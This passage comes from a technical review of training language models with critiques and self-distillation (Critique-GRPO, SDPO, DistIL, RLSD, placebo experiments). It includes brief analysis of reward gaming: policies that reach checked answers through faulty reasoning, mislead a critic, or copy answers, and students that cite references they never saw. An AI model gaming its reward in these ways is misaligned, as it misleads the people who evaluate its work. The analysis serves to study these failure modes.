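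The paper gives an idealised argument for why reasons should help further. Suppose a solution has six steps, with ten options for each. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the policy may have to search a million combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy needs at most about 60 attempts. If the critique also supplies the right step, it needs about six. This assumes that the critique is correct and that the policy follows it perfectly.

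However, the step-by-step critiques do more than locate errors. The example Zhang and colleagues print also outlines the correct approach and gives the final answer. Some of the benchmarks are also very small. For Qwen2.5-7B, solving nine more problems on a 40-problem competition set accounts for 2.8 of the 4.4 points gained over Dr. GRPO. Three problems on another competition account for most of the difference between step-by-step critiques and verdicts with answers. The three kinds of critique finished in the same order with Qwen3-8B, which is some reassurance.

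The gains don't seem to depend on GPT-4o's superior knowledge. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers, it reached 68.1 per cent, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. Making the critiques more detailed, from about 680 to 2,080 tokens, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.1 to 46.0.

Zhang and colleagues also added the method's components one at a time. Including a random revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions raised it by another 0.7. Reweighting unlikely tokens added 3.1 points, the largest gain. The critique therefore accounts for less of the improvement than the main comparison with GRPO suggests, although the reweighting applies only to revisions, so its effect still depends on having useful ones.

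### What the reason and the reward each control

In Critique-GRPO, the reason a critique gives influences which revision the policy writes, and so which tokens the update can reinforce. The reward sets the update's direction and size. Suppose two critics reject the same solution, one because of step two and the other because of step five. If both critiques lead to correct revisions, both revisions get an advantage of 0.875, but the updates raise the probability of different text. If neither does, both updates are zero. The method therefore passes the same-verdict test only when at least one critique leads to a correct revision.

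The reward doesn't depend on whether the revision followed the critique. Without a KL penalty, any policy that always earns a reward of 1 is optimal, and the critiques only affect which of these policies training moves towards. A policy can therefore game the reward in much the same ways as in ordinary GRPO. If the checker looks only at the final answer, a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning gets full credit. In the version that takes its reward from the critic's conclusion, a solution that misleads the critic also gets full credit.

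If a critique contains the answer, the policy could also copy that answer onto the end of a faulty solution. The first column of the table suggests that this was rare, at least with short critiques. Copying would have solved nearly every failed question, but the policy solved only 6.9 per cent of them when given the correct answer, slightly fewer than when given the verdict alone.

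## SDPO, where the model rereads its own attempt with feedback

In Critique-GRPO, a critique affects the weights only if it leads to a correct revision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no revision. The model recomputes the token probabilities for the answer it has already written, with the feedback in its prompt, and training moves its probabilities without the feedback towards these new ones. The reasons in the feedback can therefore influence the update at every token, even when all the attempts at a problem fail.

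### Scoring one answer twice

The policy first answers a question $x$ as the student. For a programming problem, a test program runs the answer $y$ and returns feedback $f$, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused the crash. The same model then acts as the self-teacher. Its prompt contains the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly, but it doesn't write a new solution. Instead, the training code gives it the student's answer and records the probability it assigns to each token in that answer and to the alternatives at each position. This takes one extra pass through the model, which is much faster than writing another answer.

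The loss measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's at each position:

$$L = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, the teacher could lower the loss by ignoring the feedback and agreeing with the student. Averaged over the student's answers, the gradient is

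$$\nabla L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})}\big[A_t(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big], \qquad A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The advantage $A_t(v)$ is positive for a token $v$ that the feedback makes more likely, negative for one it makes less likely, and zero where the student and teacher assign the token the same probability. The update otherwise has the same form as GRPO's, so existing GRPO code needs little change.

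Suppose a summary of the library story has reached "The council voted to close the library, saving", and the feedback is that the article gives no figure for the savings. The table shows how a small step of size $\eta$ changes each logit, using made-up probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "£2" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | $-0.47\eta$ |
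| "£1" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | $-0.01\eta$ |
| "money" | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 | $+0.30\eta$ |
| "public" | 0.10 | 0.30 | +1.10 | $+0.17\eta$ |

Each change is the student's probability for the token times the gap between the token's advantage and the average advantage. Here the average is −0.61. If training gave "£2" a score of −1, as Text2Grad does, the logit of "£1" would rise by $0.10\eta$. In SDPO that logit falls slightly, because the teacher's predictions are conditioned on feedback explaining why "£2" is wrong.

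GRPO would give every token of the finished summary the same advantage. In its coding experiments, SDPO computes 21 advantages at each position, one for each of the student's 20 most likely tokens and one for all other tokens combined. A 300-token program therefore has 6,300 advantages instead of one.

### Different reasons, different updates

SDPO can pass the same-verdict test because critiques that give different reasons put different text in the teacher's prompt. Text2Grad made identical updates whether the critic said that the article gives no figure or that the figure makes the closure sound too attractive. In SDPO, the first complaint might lead the teacher to favour "money" after "saving", and the second might lead it to favour "only".

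SDPO can also respond to omissions, which leave no faulty token for Text2Grad to penalise. If a summary doesn't name the chair, a teacher that has read a complaint about this can raise the probability of "on" after "close the library". That word could begin the phrase "on the vote of its chair, Maria Okafor".

However, if another attempt in the group has succeeded, the standard prompt shows the teacher that solution and leaves out the error message, so two different error messages produce the same update. The test also shows only that a reason can change the update. The next section describes experiments that give the teacher irrelevant text, which help measure how much the content matters.

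### One log-ratio for the whole response

Although SDPO has thousands of advantages, those of the tokens the student actually wrote add up to a familiar kind of number. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

$$\sum_t A_t(y_t) = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, f)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

If the feedback changes the probabilities of only two tokens in a response, one from 0.60 to 0.15 and the other from 0.20 to 0.50, their log-ratios sum to −0.47, the logarithm of 0.625. The response is therefore 0.625 times as likely under the teacher as under the student.

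This log-ratio is the reward in an ordinary scalar objective. Hold the feedback and the teacher fixed, and let $q(y)$ be the probability the teacher gives to a whole response. For any reference policy,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the KL-penalised objective from the first section, with $\beta = 1$ and reward $\log(q/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its optimal policy is $q$. If the reference policy is the student before the update, the reward is the log-ratio above. Hübotter and colleagues make the same connection in a slightly different form, describing $\log q$ as an implicit reward that the teacher defines.

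A scalar reward could therefore describe SDPO's target, but SDPO's updates weight each token individually. The scalar also depends on the content of the feedback, so SDPO uses more of a critique than its verdict.

To test how well a single number per response works, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each response and used the average for every token, as GRPO does with its reward. This version clearly beat GRPO. It did worse than scoring only the most likely token at each position, and scoring many likely tokens at each position did best. A scalar from rereading an answer with feedback can therefore be more useful than a pass-or-fail reward. Part of its benefit may come from groups in which every attempt fails, where GRPO has no signal.

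A policy could gain undeserved credit only by exploiting the model's own reading of the feedback. A response keeps its probability if it still looks plausible to the model given the feedback, so a fault that the feedback doesn't mention, or that the model doesn't understand, may go unpenalized. A later section covers how training can collapse under such a teacher.

### Results with and without written feedback

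On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2 per cent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, using half of the tests to produce feedback and all of them to measure accuracy. The figures therefore measure how well the model learned the problems it was trained on under each method.

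A second experiment, on science questions and tool use, had no written feedback. A checker reported only whether an answer was right, and SDPO showed the teacher a correct answer from the same group. SDPO's accuracy averaged 70.2 per cent, against 66.6 for GRPO (the detailed results average to 70.0 and 66.8). About nine tenths of the difference came from chemistry, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on biology with both starting models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. These results support rescoring as a way to assign credit, but they don't test the value of written reasons, since the teacher saw no critiques.

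Nine very hard programming problems provide better evidence for written feedback. On each, the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. Until an attempt succeeded, the written feedback was the teacher's only guidance. SDPO updated the model after every 16 attempts and found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling and 35.6 per cent for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. The teacher's initial accuracy was zero on all nine problems, so it could assign useful advantages without being able to solve the problem.

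SDPO depends on a model that can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it fell behind GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted average of SDPO's and GRPO's advantages, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's. This helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

### Keeping the teacher stable

Since the student and the teacher are the same model, each update can also change the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues compared four ways of handling this on the programming problems:

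| Teacher | Best accuracy by step 90, % |
|---|---|
| Always has the student's latest weights | 36.1 |
| Keeps the initial weights | 48.8 |
| Follows the student slowly | 49.3 |
| Mixes the initial and latest probabilities | 50.6 |

With the latest weights, training eventually diverged. The slow version uses an exponential moving average, so after each step the teacher's new weights are 99 per cent of its old weights plus 1 per cent of the student's. The mixed version averages the two teachers' log-probabilities, and the initial teacher counts for 99 per cent of the average. The frozen teacher did nearly as well as these two, so most of SDPO's gain here did not require the teacher to improve during training.

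For the science questions, Hübotter and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities and $m$ is their average, it is

$$\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

This treats the student and teacher symmetrically, and earlier work found that it made distillation from separate teachers more stable. The main coding experiments kept the original divergence.

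### Error messages and correct solutions

Another experiment on the programming problems varied the information given to the teacher. The table shows how often the teacher wrote a correct solution before training, and the student's accuracy after up to 60 training steps.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher before training, % | Student after training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5 | 39.9 |
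| A correct solution from the group | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With error messages alone, the student did about as well as GRPO did after 80 steps. SDPO clearly beat GRPO only when the teacher could also see correct solutions. Much like the revisions in ILF, these solutions supply wording as well as information about faults. The two kinds of feedback complement each other because error messages are available even when no attempt has succeeded.

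Showing the teacher the student's attempt made it more likely to repeat the attempt's mistakes. The teacher's own solutions produced the same test output as the student's 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when it didn't see the attempt. After training, the student also explored fewer alternatives.

### Why a better teacher can lower the reward

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that, because of this bias, a step towards the teacher can lower the student's reward even if the teacher earns a higher expected reward than the student.

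Their proof uses an idealised update, the natural policy gradient. For SDPO's loss, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies each response's probability by $(q(y)/\pi(y))^{\eta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The expected reward $J$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\Big(r(y),\, \log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big).$$

The step helps only if this covariance is positive, meaning better responses tend to have higher log-ratios. A higher average reward for the teacher doesn't guarantee this. The log-ratio has no lower limit, so one response that the teacher gives almost zero probability can dominate the covariance.

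Agrawal and colleagues construct a case with an excellent, a mediocre and a bad response. The following numbers illustrate the same problem:

| Response | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Expected reward | | 0.375 | 0.755 | 0.355 |

The teacher is far better than the student and gives the bad response less probability than the student does. But training pushes hardest against the mediocre response, and most of the probability that response loses goes to the bad one. The student already produces the bad response often, so rescaling adds more probability to it than to the excellent one.

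If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could match it exactly, this loss would be temporary, because further training would eventually bring the student to the teacher's policy. Agrawal and colleagues therefore make a second argument, about lasting losses. An early token affects which later positions the student reaches, but SDPO's gradient treats the earlier part of each answer as given. In their two-step example, teacher and student disagree only after one of the possible first choices. SDPO's gradient for the first choice is zero, so training never changes it, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. Training with the full gradient does change the first choice, and the expected reward reaches 2/5.

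The missing term is part of the gradient of the whole-response divergence, so SDPO does not exactly optimise the scalar objective above. Hübotter and colleagues tried including the term and found no measurable benefit.

### DistIL's remedy

Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, short for distributional imitation learning. It replaces SDPO's divergence with the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

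again treating the teacher's probabilities as constants. The loss adds this up over the positions in answers that the student wrote. In the idealised update, each probability now moves by $\eta(q - \pi)$, straight towards the teacher's. The expected reward then rises by $\eta$ times the teacher's lead. In the three-response example, a small step changes the reward by $+0.38\eta$, compared with $-0.23\eta$ under SDPO's loss. The guarantee assumes that the step does not change which positions the student reaches, and that the student's weights can represent a move in the teacher's direction.

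To give credit to earlier choices, DistIL also penalises each token by the average cross-entropy at later positions. This brings back a scalar, since one number sums up everything that follows the token. Cross-entropy can be above zero even when the student and teacher agree. For example, it is 0.69 if both give two equally good wordings a probability of 0.5 each. The penalty therefore discourages choices that leave several good ways to continue, and a policy could reduce it by writing more predictable text.

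In practice, DistIL's lead over SDPO is modest. On LiveCodeBench v6, its programs passed all the tests 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 for SDPO and 40.5 for GRPO. On science questions, it averaged 76.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B after five hours of training, compared with 73.0 for SDPO. The proofs identify real gaps in SDPO's guarantees, but SDPO still outperformed GRPO in both experiments. Because DistIL changes both the loss and the credit for earlier tokens, it is hard to tell from these scores which of the two problems matters more.

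### Information that only the teacher has

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the student can't see the information behind the teacher's probabilities. They studied on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a close relative of SDPO in which the teacher reads a verified reference solution. After training, the model cited a reference solution it did not have. In one answer, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own calculation. Such citations became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

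Suppose a problem has two good solutions, one using algebra and one using a diagram, and the reference is equally likely to be either. A teacher that has read the algebraic solution begins with algebra with probability 0.9, and one that has read the other does so with probability 0.1. A student that sees neither can do no better than 0.5. Its divergence from the teacher is then

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

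whichever solution the teacher has read, and further training cannot remove this gap without giving the student information about the reference. With the divergence the other way round, as in SDPO's loss, the gap would be about 0.51.

In general, let $q_r$ be the teacher's next-token probabilities after it reads reference $r$, and let $\bar q$ be their average over possible references. Yang and colleagues show that

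$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_r \,\|\, \pi)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi) + I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the reference and the next token, which measures how much the reference reveals about that token. The student can reduce the first term to zero, but it has no influence over the second.

When the student reaches the average, the two teachers pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the pulls cancel when averaged over references. But a training set usually pairs each problem with one reference, so the pull on that problem is always in the same direction. The student can follow it by memorising which reference belongs to which problem. Yang and colleagues argue that these pulls come to dominate once the student has learned most of what it legitimately can, which would explain the early gains and the later decline.

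The decomposition is exact, but it doesn't prove that accuracy must fall, because the average gradient is the same as it would be for the ideal target $\bar q$. The evidence of harm comes from experiments in which Yang and colleagues counted leaks in OPSD and its variants. Leakage rose whether the student learned from the teacher's full distribution or only from the teacher's probability for a single token. SDPO's teacher sees error messages or the student's own solutions, so the same rates may not apply.

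The argument still applies to SDPO. An error message depends on the whole program, so it gives the teacher information about code that comes later. If the message names a faulty variable, the teacher can predict that variable before the program has introduced it, while the student has no such clue.

### Letting the verifier set the direction

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, RLSD, uses a verifier to decide whether to make an answer more or less likely, and the teacher to decide how much each token counts. It starts with GRPO's advantage $A$ for the whole answer and computes

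$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

The clip limits values to between 0.8 and 1.2. Tokens that the teacher's information supports get more credit in a correct answer, and tokens it counts against get more blame in a wrong one. The weight is always positive, so the teacher can't turn blame into credit.

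Suppose a wrong answer has a GRPO advantage of −0.58 and contains the two tokens from the earlier example. At the start of training $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the methods assign these advantages:

| Student to teacher | GRPO | SDPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.15 | −0.58 | −1.39 | −0.64 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | −0.58 | +0.92 | −0.52 |

SDPO reinforces the second token because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Because the answer as a whole was wrong, RLSD still penalises the token, but slightly less than GRPO would.

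### Whether this returns control to the scalar

In RLSD, the scalar alone determines the direction of the update and mostly determines its size. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the clip keeps the teacher from changing any token's advantage by more than 10 per cent. In the published settings, $\lambda$ then falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, after which the formula is the same as GRPO's.

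Like GRPO, RLSD learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. In a mixed group, two critiques with the same verdict can lead to slightly different updates, unless clipping makes their weights the same. If a policy always satisfies the verifier, every advantage is zero, however the teacher rates its answers. As in Critique-GRPO, a policy can therefore be rewarded for bad answers that the verifier accepts.

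In exchange, a mistaken teacher can do much less damage. RLSD's weights still depend on information that the student doesn't have, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as structurally immune to leakage. The clip limits how much of this information reaches the update, but some still does.

RLSD averaged 56.2 per cent on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 53.9 for GRPO, 52.7 for SDPO and 52.5 for OPSD. The lead of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprising, given how little the teacher can change. RLSD's teacher received only the correct final answer, so the experiment did not test whether the method can use the reasons in a critique.

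In *H²SD*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) did not find the same advantage on logic puzzles and mathematics. RLSD scored slightly below GRPO overall with both models, 35.8 against 36.6 per cent with the larger and 25.1 against 27.2 per cent with the smaller. They argue that RLSD can't suggest alternatives after a failure because it only reweights tokens the student has already written.

Cai and colleagues' own method, H²SD, treats correct and wrong answers differently. For correct answers, it uses weights like RLSD's. For wrong answers, it uses a loss like SDPO's, with a frozen teacher that reads a hint from a stronger model. The hint contains the main steps and the final answer. H²SD averaged 50.1 per cent with the larger model, and most of its lead over GRPO came from Sudoku. At the start of training, 55.5 per cent of the Sudoku groups contained no correct answer, so GRPO could learn nothing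 from them. When they swapped the two treatments, the model did worse than before training on all three kinds of puzzle.

They also replaced the hint with a checker's description of the errors in the failed attempt, which is much closer to a critique. On Sudoku, training with the description gave 19.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.5 with the hint and 19.3 for the untrained model. On Calcudoku, an arithmetic puzzle, the description raised accuracy from 35.2 to 39.8 per cent, no better than GRPO's 40.0. In these tests, a description of the errors was much less useful than a worked solution, even though the teacher had full control over the update after a failure.

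## Experiments that remove or replace the content of the feedback

In SDPO and related methods, the self-teacher differs from the student mainly in what its prompt contains. Feedback may improve training through its content, but it also changes the prompt in other ways. It makes the prompt longer, may add worked mathematics, and may lead the model to copy its style. Researchers can separate these effects with a placebo context, which is irrelevant text of the same form as the real feedback. If students trained with the placebo improve just as much, the gain doesn't depend on the feedback's information about the problem.

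Most of the experiments that train students on placebos replace reference solutions, so they bear on critiques only indirectly.

### Solutions to a different problem

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo test on OPSD, a method related to SDPO in which the teacher reads a verified solution. In their variant, OP²SD, the teacher instead reads a different problem with its solution, and the teacher's prompt says that this example is neither a solution nor a hint. The student's prompt, the frozen teacher and the loss stay the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three sets of 30 competition problems.

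| Model | Before training | Matching solution (OPSD) | Another problem's solution (OP²SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

On average, the wrong solution worked at least as well as the right one. The smallest model's gains may have little to do with the solutions, because the 1.7B student improved even when its teacher read only the problem. A difference in mode may explain this. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering, which their developers call thinking, or answer directly. Following the original OPSD recipe, the 1.7B student answered directly while its teacher scored the answers in thinking mode. The two larger models used direct mode as both student and teacher, so a difference in mode can't explain their gains.

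Ichihara and colleagues then varied what the 4B teacher read. Before training, the model averaged 18.7 per cent on the same three sets.

| What the teacher read besides the problem | Accuracy after training, % |
|---|---|
| One algebra solution, the same throughout training | 28.5 |
| The same solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| The same solution in more than three times as many words | 26.0 |
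| Solved physics problems | 15.9 |
| The correct answer to the student's problem | 15.3 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

A single irrelevant solution containing a mistake produced the full gain, but physics problems and the trivial sum left the model worse than before. Students trained on the physics examples often gave repetitive answers that never ended. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial piece of worked mathematics changes how the teacher behaves, and that the student learns this behaviour.

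The student in the last row almost stopped solving problems, which is odd. If a teacher had the same weights, mode and prompt as its student, their predictions would match exactly and the first updates would be zero. Evidently something other than missing mathematical information can damage the model, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt or the loss itself, and a worked solution may help partly by preventing that damage. Each condition had only one training run, so nobody knows how much these figures would change if the runs were repeated.

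### Training with no reference

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured more carefully how much a reference adds. Their dataset, AMPLE-MATH, has 5,319 problems, each with six versions of the reference that all end with the same correct answer. The shortest version gives only the answer, in about 13 tokens, and the longest gives a model's entire reasoning, in about 4,900. Outlines, summaries and a polished "clean" solution fall in between.

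They compared these with a teacher given no reference and one given the answer to a different problem. During training, the student answered directly and the teacher scored in thinking mode. In the final tests, the student could think before answering. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's gain over its starting accuracy, in percentage points. Gains on AMPLE-MATH's own test problems were measured after 100 training steps, and gains on the three competition sets after 50.

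| What the teacher read | AMPLE-MATH | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 | 4.1 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 | 3.7 |
| The clean solution | 3.10 | 4.9 |
| The full reasoning | 2.38 | 2.3 |

Much of the gain came without any reference. The clean solution added 1.30 points on AMPLE-MATH, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 2.41. That result would be statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested six versions, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to succeed by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the strongest of the six results to have a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.02, and the result was not significant after the correction. A small benefit from the clean solution remains plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

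If the reference did not produce most of the gain, the difference between the teacher's thinking mode and the student's direct mode may have. The student's direct and thinking modes share the same weights, so learning from a thinking teacher's scores on direct answers can also change how the student thinks. The gains were largest on problems that the original model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62 per cent of the time in thinking mode. If this explanation is right, training gave the model better access to reasoning it could already do.

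SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, gained more from a reference. After 50 steps, training with the full reasoning added 2.0 points over training without a reference. After 100 steps, every version the researchers followed that far had fallen below the original model, though the one with the full reasoning had fallen least. When they tested the 50-step students in direct mode instead, the student trained with the full reasoning scored 10.6 points lower than the one trained without a reference. A claim that a reference helps therefore needs to specify the mode and the stage of training.

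In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed information more gradually. Their teachers read a full solution, a named strategy, a general way of framing the problem, its category, or the bare answer. The category labels averaged about 18 tokens, while the solutions averaged 657. For the 4B and 8B models, the labels led to peak accuracy 1.2 and 0.6 points higher than the full solutions did, and the bare answers came within 0.2 points of them. For the 1.7B model, the full solution did best. These students also answered directly while their teacher used thinking mode, so the difference in modes may have helped all of them.

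### How irrelevant text might help

In their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) note that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores, an effect that earlier studies did not find with Llama or OLMo models. They recommend comparing real privileged information with null or random information, and repeating the comparison outside the Qwen family. AMPLE-MATH follows both recommendations, while OP²SD follows only the first.

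The loss used in many of these experiments could also produce some of the effect. OPSD compares the teacher's probabilities $q$ with the student's probabilities $\pi$, but it caps the contribution of each possible next token. With the cap of 0.05 used for AMPLE-MATH, the loss at one position is

$$\sum_v \min\Big\{q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)},\; 0.05\Big\}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "then" a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The term for "so" is about 0.053, which is above the cap, so it no longer affects the gradient. The term for "then" is about −0.048, and making "then" more likely lowers it further. Training with the cap therefore moves the student further from 0.5, when without the cap it would move the student back towards it.

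A small difference between teacher and student can therefore grow into a strong preference, whatever the teacher's prompt contains. This might sharpen a model that already tends towards good answers and damage one that has started to repeat itself. This possibility follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it is another reason not to assume that a student's improvement came from information in the teacher's prompt.

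### Critiques that repeat the student's correct steps

Even a solution to the right problem may be a poor guide to the student's attempt, because it can take a different approach. A critique can address the steps the student wrote. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared solutions with critiques, using Qwen3-1.7B as the student. A frozen 32-billion-parameter critic read the problem, the reference solution and the student's numbered steps. It copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, staying as close as it could to the student's approach.

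They tested on 30 problems and sampled 12 answers to each. The table shows average accuracy and the number of correct answers it represents.

| Training | Average accuracy, % | Correct answers out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 71 |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.56 | 110 |
| Self-distillation with the step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 129 |

The critique beat the reference solution by 19 answers on a test of only 30 problems. Robert and Qader report that on a test of this size, two random seeds for generating answers can give scores up to 15 points apart. Averaging over 12 answers reduces that noise but doesn't make the 30 problems more representative. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best checkpoint for each measure, which they chose using the test problems. This makes every method look better than it would on new problems, especially methods whose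 scores fluctuate.

The larger gap, between GRPO and either kind of self-distillation, has another possible explanation. Both self-distilled students answered directly while a thinking teacher scored them, and the GRPO student had no teacher. AMPLE-MATH showed that a thinking teacher can help a student that answers directly even without a reference, but Kara and Ersoy did not test this as a control. The comparison between the solution and the critique is fairer because the student answered directly and the teacher used thinking in both cases. However, the critique also contained a much larger model's corrections, so the comparison does not isolate a single difference between the two kinds of feedback.

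The token advantages suggest why the critique might work better. When the teacher was given the reference solution, it assigned negative advantages to almost every token, even in an entirely correct answer, because the solution used different phrasing and a different approach. With the critique, it assigned positive advantages to the correct steps and strongly negative ones after the mistake.

This pattern depended on the critic repeating the correct steps. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct", the teacher's advantages for that step became mostly negative. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the cause is induction heads, which are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. The teacher can predict the student's words by copying them if the critique repeats the step, but may prefer different wording if the critique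 only praises it.

In the library example, a critic might approve of the sentence "The council voted to close the library." If the critic repeats the sentence in the critique, training reinforces it. If the critic writes only that the first sentence is accurate, the teacher might assign a higher probability to "Councillors chose to shut the library", and training would make the approved wording less likely. The two critiques give the same verdict and reason, but their updates have opposite effects on the probability of the approved wording. So when changing a critique's text changes the update, the cause may be the critique's wording rather than its meaning.

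### Measuring the reaction to an error

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, used a placebo to measure the content of critiques more directly. They took wrong answers that models had written to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and marked where the reasoning first went wrong. One model proposed each error, and they kept it only if two other models both accepted it. They recorded how a teacher's token probabilities changed around the error when it read a reference solution or a critique.

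Each real context had a placebo of the same kind. For a reference solution, it was another problem's solution of similar length. For a critique, it was a critique of an answer to another problem. Let $b$ be the real context and $\tilde b$ its placebo. Subtracting the placebo's effect on the token $y_t$ that the student wrote leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, b, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, \tilde b, y_{<t})},$$

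because the probability without any context cancels out. Suppose the student gives "£2" a probability of 0.60. The teacher gives it 0.15 after reading that the article contains no figure, and 0.50 after reading a critique of some other summary. SDPO's advantage is −1.39, of which −0.18 would have appeared with the placebo. The remaining −1.20 comes from the content of the critique.

To see whether the teacher reacts to the error in particular, Maniparambil and colleagues computed an error-span Z score. They averaged the signal over the 20 tokens after the faulty sentence and compared it with up to 12 similar windows after sound sentences earlier in the same answer:

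$$Z = \frac{\text{mean after the error} - \text{average of the other windows}}{\text{standard deviation of the other windows}}.$$

If the signal averages −0.8 after the error and −0.2 in the other windows, with a standard deviation of 0.4, then $Z$ is −1.5. Finally, they subtracted the score from treating a random sound sentence as the error, so a teacher that doesn't react to errors should score about zero.

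They calculated two versions of the score. The location score uses the change in the teacher's whole distribution and is positive if that change is larger after the error than elsewhere. The correction score uses the probability of the student's own tokens and is negative if the teacher discourages the student's continuation. Because the window starts after the faulty sentence, the correction score measures pressure to stop and reconsider more than pressure against the mistaken words.

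The table gives the location score followed by the correction score, with Qwen3-1.7B as both student and teacher. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the critiques in the middle three rows.

| What the teacher read | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Full critique | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
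| Explanations only | +0.48 / −0.47 | +0.75 / −0.58 | +0.61 / −0.30 |
| Quotes only | +0.71 / −0.16 | +0.94 / −0.39 | +0.69 / −0.27 |
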